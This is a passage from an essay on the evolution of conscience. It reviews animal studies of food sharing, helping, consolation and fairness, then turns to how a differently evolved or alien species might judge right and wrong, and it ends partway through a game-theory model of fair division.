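Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four circumstances has a 30 per cent chance of occurring in an intelligent social species, independently of the others. If conscience requires all four, it arises in fewer than 1 per cent of such species (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If any one is enough, it arises in about 76 per cent, because all four are missing in only 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In reality the circumstances would often occur together, since animals that raise their young jointly are also likely to find food jointly. That would narrow the gap between the two figures, but it would still be large.

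One circumstance alone is probably not enough to produce morality. The babies in Hrdy's account might become eager to please without ever having a rule, and the bullies in Boehm's might learn only to be careful. But nothing in the four accounts suggests that only spears could restrain the strong or that only hunting could make partners depend on each other. Another species would need a reason to care what its companions think, a reason to control itself, and some way of agreeing on standards. Ordinary social life could supply both reasons in many ways.

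Agreeing on standards is harder without language. Darwin's account needs language at its third step, and it is hard to see how Kitcher's rules or Tomasello's group-wide norms could have developed far without it. Even Ayala, who derives conscience from intelligence, suspects that the necessary reasoning appeared only with creative language. Animals without language might still punish one another and learn what to avoid, but they could hardly discuss whether a punishment was fair or blame someone for an act they had not seen. So if "human-level intelligence" includes language, Darwin was probably right that a permanently social species with such intelligence would develop some kind of conscience. If a species could be as good as humans at making tools and solving problems without having language, the case for expecting it to develop a conscience is much weaker.

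## What other animals show

The theories of how conscience began all describe the human lineage. Other social animals have faced some of the same problems from different starting points. If several of them independently evolved some part of morality, that part probably does not depend on anything peculiar to human ancestors.

Two species may share a behaviour because both inherited it from a common ancestor, so the similarity alone does not prove that the behaviour evolved independently in each. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor some six to eight million years ago. If both comfort their friends, comforting probably evolved once, before the lineages separated. The human lineage separated from that of rats roughly 90 million years ago, from that of ravens more than 300 million years ago, and from that of octopuses more than 500 million years ago. The longer two lineages have been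 apart, the less likely it is that they inherited a similar trait from a common ancestor, and the stronger the similarity is as evidence of convergence.

A trait can also be partly inherited and partly convergent. Bats and birds inherited forelimbs from the same early four-legged ancestor, but their forelimbs became wings separately.

### Vampire bats that feed each other

Common vampire bats eat only blood and can starve after two or three nights without it. A bat that has fed often regurgitates blood for a roost-mate that has not. According to *Reciprocity*, a review of how animals return favours, no other bats do this, so the habit probably evolved among vampire bats, independently of food sharing in primates.

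Gerald Wilkinson described food sharing among wild bats in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (1984). Of the 110 donations he saw, 70 per cent were from mothers to their pups, and most of the rest also went to close relatives. He concluded that sharing depended on both relatedness and the opportunity to receive food in return, but kin selection could explain most of the donations.

Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, studied captive bats that had lived together for years, so that relatives and non-relatives were equally familiar. Over two years they fasted 20 bats one at a time and saw sharing on 48 days. The amount of food a bat had received from another was 8.5 times more important than relatedness in predicting how much it gave that bat. About 64 per cent of the pairs that shared food were unrelated, close to the 67 per cent expected if bats ignored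 kinship.

Critics had suggested simpler explanations. Bats might mistake non-relatives for kin, feed anyone in the group, or give up food to stop a hungry bat from pestering them. Pestering is unlikely to be the reason, because donors started the exchange more often than recipients did. Bats might also feed others that resemble them, which would make sharing look mutual even if no bat kept track of favours.

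In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats* (2020), Carter, Farine and colleagues tested this by bringing together females from two distant sites in Panama. Over 15 months, about half of the possible new pairs began grooming, but only 11 per cent began sharing food. A bat groomed its future donor more and more often until the donor first fed it, and then the increase stopped. Strangers formed these relationships faster when they had no other partners. If bats simply fed those that resembled them, they should have shared food at once, and more often in large groups with more bats to choose from.

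Vampire bats also seem to gain from having several donors. *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* describes an experiment in which researchers fasted 14 females and stopped their usual donors from feeding them. Females that had fed more non-relatives received more food from outside the family, according to *Study shows vampire bats feed group mates to ensure others will feed* (2015).

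The decisive test of reciprocity would be to prevent one bat from repaying another and see whether the other stops feeding it. Carter and Wilkinson pointed this out in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (2013), but no one had run the test by 2020. In the captive group, the amount a bat gave a partner on one occasion was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the amount it had last received from that partner. So there is good evidence that bats form lasting relationships in which both sides give food, but weaker evidence that the threat of losing help maintains those relationships.

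We also don't know whether a vampire bat that shares food cares about the hungry bat it feeds. *The smell of hunger* reports that Norway rats give more food to a partner that smells hungry, and suggests that vampire bats may use odour too. An animal could respond to such a cue whether or not it cared about its partner.

### Rats that free trapped companions

Evidence of caring has to come from experiments that vary another animal's distress. In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with its cagemate shut in a narrow tube. The free rat could open the tube by tipping over a heavy door, but nobody had trained it to. Each pair had one session a day for 12 days, and the rats that learned to open the door took about a week.

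| What was in the tube | Free rats tested | Rats that learned to open it reliably |
|---|---|---|
| A trapped cagemate | 30 | 23 |
| A toy rat | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing | 20 | 2 |
| Nothing, with a free cagemate behind a screen | 12 | 2 |

In another test, the arena contained a second tube holding five chocolate chips. The rats opened both tubes equally quickly, and the freed rat ate 1.5 of the chips on average. When the other tube was empty, the rats ate nearly all the chips.

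The free rats may just have wanted company. To check, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues made the tube open into a separate compartment, so that the two rats could not touch afterwards. For about a month, nine rats kept opening it for a cagemate, but they gave up when the tube was empty. But all nine had first learned to open the door when doing so brought company. In 2014 Alan Silberberg and colleagues reported that rats opened the door more readily when release led to contact, and argued that a desire for contact could explain the behaviour. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, note that researchers still disagree. Their rats opened the tube sooner for a cagemate than when it was empty, which both explanations predict.

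The free rat may instead open the door to relieve its own distress. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues accept this possibility, saying that the rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". In 2016 Ben-Ami Bartal and others gave rats midazolam, which reduces anxiety. The drugged rats mostly failed to free their companions but still opened a tube containing chocolate. This suggests that the helper's own distress contributes to helping, but it doesn't show that relief is the goal. A person who felt no distress might also be slower to notice that a friend needed help. Rats could be like Sober and Wilson's hedonistic parent, who helps a child only to feel better, or like their altruistic one.

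Rats are also selective about whom they help. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) found that rats freed strangers as readily as cagemates if the strangers belonged to a familiar strain. Albino rats did not free black-and-white strangers unless they had lived with a black-and-white rat. Albino rats raised from birth among black-and-white rats freed black-and-white strangers but not albino ones. Their choice of whom to help therefore depended on the rats they had lived with, not on an inborn preference for their own strain.

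### Consolation in voles

Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together. Burkett, Andari and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, separated pairs of voles and gave one of each pair five tones with mild electric shocks over 24 minutes. The other vole neither saw nor felt the shocks. After they were reunited, the unshocked vole groomed its companion sooner and for longer than after a separation without shocks. The grooming also seemed to help. Shocked voles that rested alone were more anxious afterwards than voles that had not been shocked, while those that rejoined their companions were not.

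Voles groomed their mates, siblings and familiar cagemates more than usual after those animals had received electric shocks, but they didn't do the same for strangers. The effect disappeared when the researchers blocked receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex for oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and social bonds. This brain region is also active when humans feel empathy.

The simpler explanation is again that the helper calms itself. The unshocked vole's level of a stress hormone rose to closely match its companion's when a transparent barrier with holes kept them apart, but not when they could touch. Burkett and colleagues suggest that consoling may reduce the consoler's own stress. However, they argue that it is not just a general way of coping, because the shocked voles were also stressed and did not groom more. This is good evidence that voles respond differently to another's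 distress than to their own, but it does not show whether they want their companion to feel better for its own sake.

Meadow voles, which are closely related but do not form pairs, showed no such response. Most macaques don't either, although they are much more closely related to humans than voles are. Burkett and colleagues conclude that consolation does not require advanced intelligence and appears only under particular social and evolutionary conditions.

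They also think it grew out of the brain systems for maternal care, which all mammals inherited. According to Discover's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, Frans de Waal, who worked on the vole study, suggested the same origin for the rats' behaviour and thought these systems also underlie empathy in apes, dolphins and elephants. If he is right, caring mammals share one inherited basis for caring, though different lineages may have separately extended it from infants to adults. Concern for companions would then be fairly easy for a mammal to evolve, but this would tell us little about a species with no history of parental care.

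Birds are more useful here because their parental care probably evolved independently of mammals'. Orlaith Fraser and Thomas Bugnyar reported in 2010 that ravens sit close to companions that have just lost a fight and touch them gently, especially if the two have a close relationship. In 2020 Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern gave grey parrots tokens that only a neighbour could exchange for food. Seven of eight parrots passed tokens through a hole to the neighbour, and they passed fewer when the neighbour could not use them. Blue-headed macaws in the same experiment rarely passed tokens. The samples are small, and a raven might approach a loser to avoid being attacked next. Still, ravens and parrots are the best evidence so far that something like concern for companions has evolved more than once. Its evolution in birds was not completely independent of mammals, though, because birds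 have a hormone very similar to oxytocin that dates from before the two lineages separated.

### Shared childcare and spontaneous helping

If Hrdy is right that shared childcare made human ancestors care what others felt, other primates that share childcare should also be unusually considerate. Judith Burkart and colleagues tested a related prediction in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014). They gave the same task to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including human children. A group member could pull a handle to bring food within reach of the others, but could not get the food itself, and letting go of the handle moved the food out of reach. The researchers compared these sessions with ones in which pulling would help nobody.

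In one study of primates, the amount of infant care by individuals other than the mother predicted helping much better than brain size, cooperative hunting or any other explanation tested. Children, marmosets and tamarins often provided food to others, while chimpanzees seldom did. Chimpanzees have much larger brains than marmosets, which counts against the idea that intelligence by itself makes animals helpful.

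But the 15 species are not 15 independent tests, because marmosets and tamarins belong to one family and probably inherited shared childcare from one ancestor. Apart from humans, nearly all the evidence for the highest levels of care comes from that family. The task also measures only one kind of help. In 2007 Felix Warneken and colleagues found that chimpanzees would release a chain so that another chimpanzee could get through a door to food, even though the helper received nothing.

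Lisa Horn and colleagues ran a more independent test in 2020 with eight species in the crow family, using a similar task in which a bird could deliver food to others. Species whose members help raise others' young delivered more food, and so did males of species that nest in colonies. Shared care therefore seems to favour spontaneous helping in both primates and birds. It does not seem to produce rules, since there is no sign that marmosets or magpies blame a companion who fails to help.

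### Monkeys and unequal pay

Sarah Brosnan and de Waal reported what looked like a sense of fairness in *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003). They trained brown capuchin monkeys to return a small stone in exchange for food. Two monkeys sat side by side and took turns. When both received cucumber, the five females in the study completed about 95 per cent of exchanges, according to Arab News' *Monkeys Know Life Isn’t Fair, and It’s Not Just Sour Grapes*. Completion fell to 60 per cent when the partner received a grape, which capuchins prefer, and to 20 per cent when the partner received a grape without returning a stone. Some monkeys kept the stone, and others threw the cucumber away.

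The rival explanation is that seeing a grape makes a monkey disappointed with cucumber, whoever gets the grape. Brosnan and de Waal tried to rule this out by placing grapes where the partner normally sat, with no partner there. The monkeys still refused more often than usual, but refusals declined during the session, whereas they increased when a partner was receiving grapes. With only five monkeys, neither trend could reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A follow-up with 13 capuchins, described in National Geographic's *Envious capuchin monkeys react badly to raw deals*, again favoured envy over greed or frustration.

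In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024), Ritov, Völter and colleagues combined the original data from 23 studies in which animals could accept or refuse a reward, covering 60,430 observations of 18 species. If animals object to inequity, they should refuse more often when a partner is treated better. If they are only disappointed, they should refuse more often whenever someone draws their attention to better food, whether or not a partner gets it. The researchers found no evidence that animals object to inequity, either across all the species together or when they looked only at chimpanzees, only at capuchins, or only at the species in which earlier studies had reported it.

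This is much stronger evidence than any of the small studies it combines, but researchers supplied data for only 23 of the 30 eligible publications, and the analysis left out other kinds of test, including most work on dogs. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) have since reported a positive result for one species in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*. Oded Ritov himself suggests, in Pohl's *Do Animals Really Understand Fairness?*, that refusals may be a social protest against the human for not treating the animals as well as possible.

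Even if capuchins object to unequal rewards, they object only when they get less. A person with a sense of fairness can also object to getting more, or to one stranger cheating another. Ritov and colleagues note that in every culture studied so far, children as young as four will give up a reward to avoid getting less than someone else. Similar experiments with people have found that they react to a partner being treated better as well as to disappointment.

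### Guilt and punishment

Dog owners often say their dogs look guilty after doing something forbidden. In 2009 Alexandra Horowitz tested this by having owners tell their dogs not to eat a treat and then leave the room. While they were away, she controlled whether the dog ate it, and she sometimes misled the owner about what had happened. The 14 dogs looked no guiltier when they had disobeyed than when they had obeyed. They looked guilty when their owners scolded them, and obedient dogs scolded by mistake looked guiltiest. The look is therefore a response to an angry owner, not evidence that a dog has judged its own conduct.

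In 2012, Katrin Riedl and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees enforce shared rules. One chimpanzee could take another's food, and a dominant chimpanzee could then drop the food out of the thief's reach. Dominant chimpanzees did this when the food had been their own, but not when it had been taken from another chimpanzee, even a close relative. They retaliated for thefts from themselves but did not seem to enforce a general rule against theft. The experiment tested only theft among captive animals. Wild chimpanzees do sometimes break up others' fights, but they can do this because they dislike the disturbance, without any idea that fighting is wrong.

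### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally closely related to humans and split from each other only one or two million years ago. They are therefore poor evidence of convergence, but they help show how quickly a social disposition can change.

Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) compiled records from 18 chimpanzee and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which observers saw 58 and inferred or suspected the rest. About two thirds of the attacks were on members of other communities, and attackers typically outnumbered their victims eight to one. They found one suspected killing by bonobos. Observers had studied bonobos for only about 92 community-years, compared with 426 for chimpanzees, but at the chimpanzee rate they would still have recorded about 33 killings.

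These attacks may benefit the attackers. Between 1998 and 2008, chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda killed at least 21 members of neighbouring groups and then took over some of those groups' land. Brian Wood and colleagues reported in 2025 that females at Ngogo had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after. An infant's risk of dying before age three fell from 41 to 8 per cent. Data from a single community cannot prove that the killings caused the change, but the result fits the theory that selection favoured killing rivals when it was safe.

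Neighbouring bonobo groups often meet peacefully and may travel together for days. Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck followed two groups at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and in 2023 they reported that unrelated adults from different groups groomed each other, shared fruit and formed alliances. But only some individuals did so, and they tended to choose outsiders who cooperated in return. Much of this help could therefore have come from partner choice rather than impartial concern.

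Bonobos are not gentle in general, either. In 2024 Maud Mouginot and colleagues compared 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori with 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. The bonobos took part in 2.8 times as many aggressive acts, and three times as many with physical contact, mostly against other males. In both species, more aggressive males mated more often. But males acted together in only 1 per cent of the bonobos' aggression, compared with about 13 per cent of the chimpanzees', and killing is much harder for one attacker than for eight.

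In 30 years of records from six bonobo communities, Surbeck and colleagues (2025) found that 85 per cent of female coalitions targeted males. This may help to explain why males do not dominate bonobo society, although it doesn't explain why males rarely cooperate against their neighbours. The primatologist Richard Wrangham has suggested that the difference began with food. South of the Congo River, bonobos did not have to compete with gorillas for plants on the ground, so they could feed in larger, more stable parties in which females could become allies. If so, the location of a river and the absence of a competitor affected how one ape treats its neighbours, which is an example of Beatty's causal dependence. Tolerance of outsiders changed without much difference in intelligence, so intelligence alone is not a reason to expect a species to be peaceful towards outsiders.

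### Intelligence without much company

Octopuses are more distantly related to humans than any other animal that solves problems as well. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. Octopuses can open jars, find their way back to a den and tell people apart. In 2010 Roland Anderson and colleagues had one person feed giant Pacific octopuses while another touched them with a bristly stick. Within two weeks the octopuses behaved differently towards the two people, even though both wore the same clothes.

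Most octopuses live alone except when mating. A mother guards her eggs and usually dies around the time they hatch, so the young grow up without parents or teachers. However, some gloomy octopuses off eastern Australia live close together, signal to each other and sometimes throw silt at their neighbours. Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues (2020) filmed octopuses hunting with fish and occasionally punching one of them. A punch may drive away a fish that takes food without contributing, but neither this nor policing among honeybees is evidence of a conscience.

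The octopus shows that considerable intelligence can evolve without much social life. This is a problem for the view that problem-solving ability brings concern for others with it, but not for Darwin, who made social instincts a separate condition. It is only weak evidence against Ayala, because octopuses are far below the level of intelligence at which he thinks moral judgement appears.

In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell asks which features of minds would evolve again on other planets. He argues that a trait is more likely to reflect something general about life if it has evolved repeatedly from very different starting points. When related species evolve the same trait by modifying the same inherited genes and tissues, the repetition may only reflect what their shared ancestry makes easy.

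Powell thinks simple minds pass this test. Vertebrates, arthropods such as insects and crabs, and cephalopods such as octopuses separately evolved active bodies, eyes that form images, and brains that combine information from the senses into a picture of their surroundings. An animal that moves quickly needs to know where things are, and there may be only a few good ways to find out. He is much more cautious about human intelligence, with its language and culture that accumulates over generations, because it has evolved in only one known lineage.

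These three groups are not completely independent, because their common ancestor already had nerve cells and some genes that now help to build eyes in all of them. Powell's conclusion may therefore hold for animals with that inheritance but be less certain for life that began elsewhere. Some parts of morality also pass his test more easily than others. Helping passes easily, since it evolved separately in microbes, insects and vertebrates. Concern for companions may have evolved in both mammals and birds, but in both it built on a brain inherited from earlier vertebrates. Nobody has found anything similar in an octopus, and conscience is known only in humans.

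### What the missing conscience tells us

No non-human species is known to have the full set of helping, caring, conscience and impartial concern. Thousands of species are social, but only humans are known to have a conscience. This is consistent with Darwin's claim, which was about animals with a near-human intellect as well as social instincts. Chimpanzees, elephants and ravens have the social instincts without the full intellect, especially if intellect includes language, and octopuses have neither.

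Suppose one person thinks 90 per cent of species that met both conditions would develop a conscience, and another thinks only 10 per cent would. Neither expects chimpanzees or octopuses to have one, because these animals do not meet the conditions. Their lack of a conscience therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either figure. It is better evidence against the broader claim that social life alone usually leads to a conscience.

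Neanderthals may have met Darwin's conditions. One Neanderthal man, whose skeleton was found in Shanidar Cave in Iraq, lived for years with a withered arm and probably one blind eye, which suggests that others helped him. His bones cannot show whether they felt obliged to. Even if Neanderthals had a conscience, it could well have had the same origin as the human one, because they shared an ancestor with modern humans less than a million years ago.

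## What a differently evolved species might think right

If a species not closely related to humans developed a conscience, its members might not condemn the acts that humans condemn. Darwin used the example of hive-bees to illustrate his view that their moral judgements would depend on how they lived. Some later writers have gone further than Darwin, and others have not gone as far.

Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, expected moral codes to differ between intelligent species at the deepest level. They found it easy to imagine a species that considered cannibalism, incest, parricide, eating each other's faeces and "the love of darkness and decay" highly moral. Many animals do some of these things to survive. If human ancestors had been some other kind of animal instead of upright, meat-eating apes of the savanna, Ruse and Wilson thought, people might do such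 things too and feel sure they were right.

Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, calls a radically different morality impossible. He agrees with Darwin that human morality comes from an evolved capacity, but he thinks that moral judgements bind everyone and that we cannot coherently conceive of a fundamentally different system for humans or aliens.

Greenberg (2011), a philosopher answering a question from the public, traces the disagreement to what people take morality to be. If moral standards bind all possible rational beings, as Kant seems to have thought, every rational species would make the same moral judgements. But if moral norms are a way for members of one species or culture to manage their dealings with each other, they could vary with the species. Greenberg imagines a culture in which showing pain is always wrong.

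But standards could bind all rational beings even if some don't recognise them. Humans are rational and still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat. A Kantian could therefore be right about morality but mistaken in expecting aliens to agree. Richards's claim also depends on what counts as a moral system. If a code that approves of killing one's parents can't count as a morality, then all moralities condemn it by definition, but some intelligent species might still live by such a code. We can ask which rules that species would teach its young and feel guilty about breaking, whether or not we call them a morality.

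### Rules that come from a species' biology

Ruse and Wilson based their argument on what they called epigenetic rules, inherited biases that make people learn some things more readily than others. In one experiment they cite, volunteers from the Dani people of New Guinea, who had very few colour words, learned invented ones. They learned about twice as fast when the words matched blue, green, yellow and red, the categories that colour words cluster around in languages across the world.

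Their moral example is incest between brothers and sisters. Children who live closely together until about the age of six rarely feel sexual attraction to each other later. Researchers found this even among unrelated children whose families wanted them to marry, in Israeli kibbutzim and in Chinese households that brought up a boy with his future wife. The inhibition is useful because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. People who know nothing about genes then make rules against incest because the idea repels them.

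If this is right, the rule against incest depends on a fact about heredity. Many fig wasps mate with their siblings inside the fig where they hatched, and a species descended from such animals might see nothing wrong with doing so. But inbreeding is harmful in a great many sexual species on Earth, so the rule might still be common among intelligent species.

Other items on the list are less alien than they sound. Many termites need gut microbes to digest wood, and they pass the microbes on by feeding each other from the anus. An intelligent species with the same digestion might think it cruel to refuse a hungry companion. Humans would find the custom disgusting, but they would recognise the principle of feeding someone in need. That would make this rule easy to translate, contrary to Ruse and Wilson's claim that nobody could translate one species' moral code into another's.

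Humans have disagreed about cannibalism too. The Wari' of the Brazilian Amazon ate their dead until the 1960s. The anthropologist Beth Conklin reports in *Consuming Grief* (2001) that they did so out of compassion for the dead and their families, and that burial in cold, wet earth horrified them. Killing a companion for food is different, because it would make every companion a danger.

According to Asla (2017), the philosopher Michael Ruse doubted in *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* (1985) that a prohibition on rape would hold on every planet, because it might rest on contingent facts such as humans having sexes. But Ruse also thought that humans and aliens might share the greatest happiness principle, which says that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. These views are compatible. A species that released its eggs and sperm into the sea would have no use for a rule against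 rape, but its members could still think it wrong to force painful contact on anyone.

A species would really disagree with us about forced sex only if the victims suffered and everyone, including the victims, thought it was right. Biology makes such agreement unlikely. Male ducks of many species force copulation on females, but the females struggle, and in some species they have evolved reproductive tracts that make unwanted fertilisation harder. Selection has given females an interest in choosing their mates, so we would expect them to object if they could talk.

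Whose objections were heard would depend on who had power. English courts treated a husband as legally incapable of raping his wife until 1991, although wives could object. A species as capable of sympathy as humans are might therefore have a repugnant rule because those harmed by the rule had no say in making it.

### Could such creatures also talk and plan?

In *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, Kracher (2006) thinks imagined aliens can teach us about morality only if their inventor describes their lives in enough detail to explain their choices, and only if they could exist in a universe like ours. The sinless aliens in C. S. Lewis's novels fail, in his view, because evolution as we understand it could not produce them. Kracher repeats a story by the architect Adolf Loos about a professor who shows a saddler a new saddle design and boasts of his imagination. The saddler answers that he would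 have the same imagination if he knew as little about horses, riding and leather. Kracher also quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley's complaint that philosophers often claim to be able to imagine a tribe "without going to the trouble of actually doing it".

Ruse and Wilson compiled their list by taking habits from various animals and giving them to an intelligent species, without asking whether the habits and the intelligence could go together. Take parricide. In some spiders the young eat their mother, which gives them a better start. But a species with language has to learn it from someone, and young that ate their mother would lose their most willing teacher. Other adults could bring them up, but those adults would have to survive having young of their own. A rule that required killing parents in their prime is therefore hard to combine with a long childhood. A rule that allowed killing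 the very old in a famine is easier to imagine, and travellers and anthropologists have reported such customs in several human societies.

The philosopher Sharon Street gives three better-described examples in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She uses them to argue against moral realism, but they also work as predictions. In each, she changes what creatures feel inclined to do before they reflect, and concludes that their considered moral judgements would presumably change too.

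Street's first imagined creatures resemble lions. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner. This matters to the males because they may have only a couple of years before rivals drive them out. Street imagines intelligent males who feel that the situation demands the killing, and mothers who don't hold it against them.

Intelligence and infanticide can occur together, since male gorillas and chimpanzees also kill infants. But real lionesses resist more than Street's do. The biologists Craig Packer and Anne Pusey found that mothers sometimes fight incoming males, and that those who defend their cubs together save more of them than a mother alone does. Language would help intelligent lionesses post guards and agree on a common defence. They would also have more to lose, because a large-brained child takes years to raise and its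 death would waste far more of its mother's effort than a cub's does. An intelligent lion society would probably argue about infanticide. Males might win that argument by force and teach everyone that a new leader has the right to kill, but it's hard to see all the mothers agreeing.

Street's bonobo-like creatures feel that sex with many partners is called for on many occasions. This is the easiest of her examples to believe. Bonobos often use sex to reduce tension, and they are about as close to having language as any living nonhuman animal. A captive bonobo named Kanzi learned to communicate using a keyboard of symbols and to follow many spoken English requests. But the example is also the closest to human morality. Some human societies insist on lifelong monogamy, while in parts of lowland South America people have traditionally believed that a child can have several biological fathers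 and have often accepted that its mother had several lovers. A species could differ from most humans about sex and still agree with them about lying, theft and murder.

The creatures modelled on social insects would differ most from humans. Street imagines that they would devote themselves to the welfare of the whole community and value their own survival only as far as it was useful to the community. A honeybee has about a million neurons and is unlikely to develop language. But this way of life doesn't require an insect's brain. Naked mole-rats are mammals, and they live in colonies where usually one female breeds and most of the others work.

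Individual judgement is harder to explain in a colonial species. If the members of a colony wanted exactly the same things, they would rarely need to persuade, blame or forgive each other, and selection might never favour the ability to do so. They would have neither the bullies Boehm describes nor the quarrels Kitcher does. If their interests differed a little, as those of honeybee workers with different fathers do, they would have conflicts to make rules about, but each would also care somewhat about its own interests. Complete devotion to the community therefore makes a conscience less likely to develop. A more believable species would be devoted to the colony most of the time but argue about who should be allowed to breed.

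Humans could still find the morality of such a species chilling. Ruse wrote in a later essay that if humans had evolved like bees, the greatest duty of females would be to throw their brothers out of the house as winter approached. Real worker bees do expel the males in autumn, when the males eat stored honey and have no more queens to mate with. Humans have used similar reasoning in emergencies. During the siege of Château Gaillard in Normandy in 1203–4, the garrison's commander expelled hundreds of civilians to save food, and many of them starved between the lines. Intelligent bees would consider such expulsions a yearly duty. Humans could understand their reasoning and still be appalled by how little the bees valued their brothers' lives.

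### Problems that every society faces

The philosopher Holmes Rolston suggests in *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* (2014) that anyone who contacts an alien civilisation should ask it whether one should tell the truth, keep promises or be just, which would be more revealing than asking only about the value of pi. He thinks the Golden Rule, treating others as you would want them to treat you, may be as universally true as the theory of relativity.

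Game theory offers an explanation of how different species would arrive at the same rules. The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma do not depend on the players' anatomy, so any species that lives by cooperating will face some of the problems that human societies face and may find similar solutions.

Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse developed this idea in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They argued that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour. The table lists each behaviour with a kind of species that might not need a rule about it.

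| Behaviour | Problem it helps to solve | Species that might not need the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Helping family | Relatives gain when they support one another | One that scatters its eggs in the sea |
| Helping the group | Individuals gain by acting together but must coordinate | One whose members feed and defend themselves alone |
| Returning favours | Someone can accept help and not repay it | One whose members rarely meet twice |
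| Being brave | Rivals can settle a contest by showing strength instead of fighting to the end | One in which nobody can tell who is stronger |
| Deferring to superiors | The weaker side can avoid injury by giving way | One in which every member is equally dangerous |
| Dividing disputed resources | Rivals want the same thing and could share it | One that needs things it cannot divide |
| Respecting possession | Rivals would otherwise fight over things already in use | One that grazes on food nobody could guard |

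Curry and his colleagues tested the prediction on ethnographies, which are accounts by anthropologists and others of how a people lives. They searched an archive of 60 societies, chosen to represent different parts of the world, for passages about ethics. In 962 cases, an account showed whether people thought one of the seven behaviours good or bad, and in 961 they thought it good. The exception was in Chuuk, in Micronesia, where, according to one account, people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of the owner. Curry and his colleagues suggested that the people of Chuuk were putting bravery ahead of respect for property.

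Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work by computer in *Moral Universals* (2024). They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven behaviours and used a program to count these words in passages about ethics from another 196 societies, bringing the total to 256. They again found most of the seven in most societies and in every region, with small differences by region and by how people got their food. Counting words is cruder than reading the passages, because it can show that people were concerned with theft more easily than it can show which thefts they condemned.

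These studies make it hard to argue that human moral codes vary without limit. They reveal less about what else the codes contain, because the researchers looked for seven behaviours they had chosen in advance. A society could approve of all seven and also forbid women to speak in public. The labels are also broad, so two peoples may both praise helping the family even if one expects a man to support his own children and the other expects him to support his sister's.

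All 256 societies are also human, and agreement among humans has several possible explanations. Curry's is that they face the same problems. Ruse and Wilson also expected human cultures to converge, but because humans share the same inherited biases, and they thought a species with different biases would have a radically different ethic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that people everywhere have used their intelligence to grasp the same real moral distinctions. Some customs may also have spread from one society to another. Studying more human societies would not show which explanation is right, since they would all have human brains. Curry's theory is easier to extend to other species, because they would at least face the same problems.

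But a shared problem can have more than one solution. Suppose two animals both want a burrow, and a fight would do them more harm than the burrow is worth. They can avoid the fight if both follow the rule that the owner keeps it, or if both follow the rule that the newcomer takes it. The biologist John Maynard Smith showed that either rule can be stable, since an animal that breaks it will fight an opponent that also refuses to retreat. Owners win in many species. But when a Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*, is driven from its hiding place and darts into another spider's, the occupant usually leaves to look for a new one and may then displace a third spider.

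A rule that lets newcomers displace owners keeps everybody moving, so it works less well when moving is hard. A species that built houses or stored food would lose most of the benefit if any visitor could claim them, so we would expect it to protect owners. Respect for possession is therefore a reasonable prediction for a species with much property, but a weaker one for a species that carries nothing and sleeps wherever it stops.

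Cooperation also gives a species a reason to have rules only for those it needs to cooperate with. Asla describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Joel Kupperman, in which aliens called Throgs conquer the Earth and discover that they enjoy watching humans being flayed alive. The Throgs recognise duties that come from agreements between equals or from the general conditions of Throg life, and neither kind covers humans. They could still approve of all seven of Curry's behaviours among themselves, so the way they treat each other might look much like the way we do.

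### Dividing a cake

Game theorists have studied the chances of convergence more closely for fair division than for any other part of morality. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms used a game in which two players find a cake that neither has a special claim to. Each demands a share without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

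Suppose there are only three possible demands: a modest one of 1/3, an equal one of 1/2 and a greedy one of 2/3. The table shows what a player gets.

| Player's demand | Partner demands 1/3 | Partner demands 1/2 | Partner demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

As in the models of helping, players who get more leave more offspring, who make the same demand as their parents. If everyone demands half, everyone gets half. A modest mutant gets only 1/3 and a greedy one gets nothing, so neither can spread, and equal division is stable.

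Suppose that half the population is modest, the other half is greedy, and they meet at random. A modest player always gets 1/3. A greedy player gets 2/3 from modest partners and nothing from greedy ones, which also averages 1/3. If greedy players become more common, they meet each other more often and their average falls below 1/3, so the population returns to an even mix. A mutant that demands half gets 1/2 from modest partners and nothing from greedy ones, so it averages 1/4, less than either type, and dies out.

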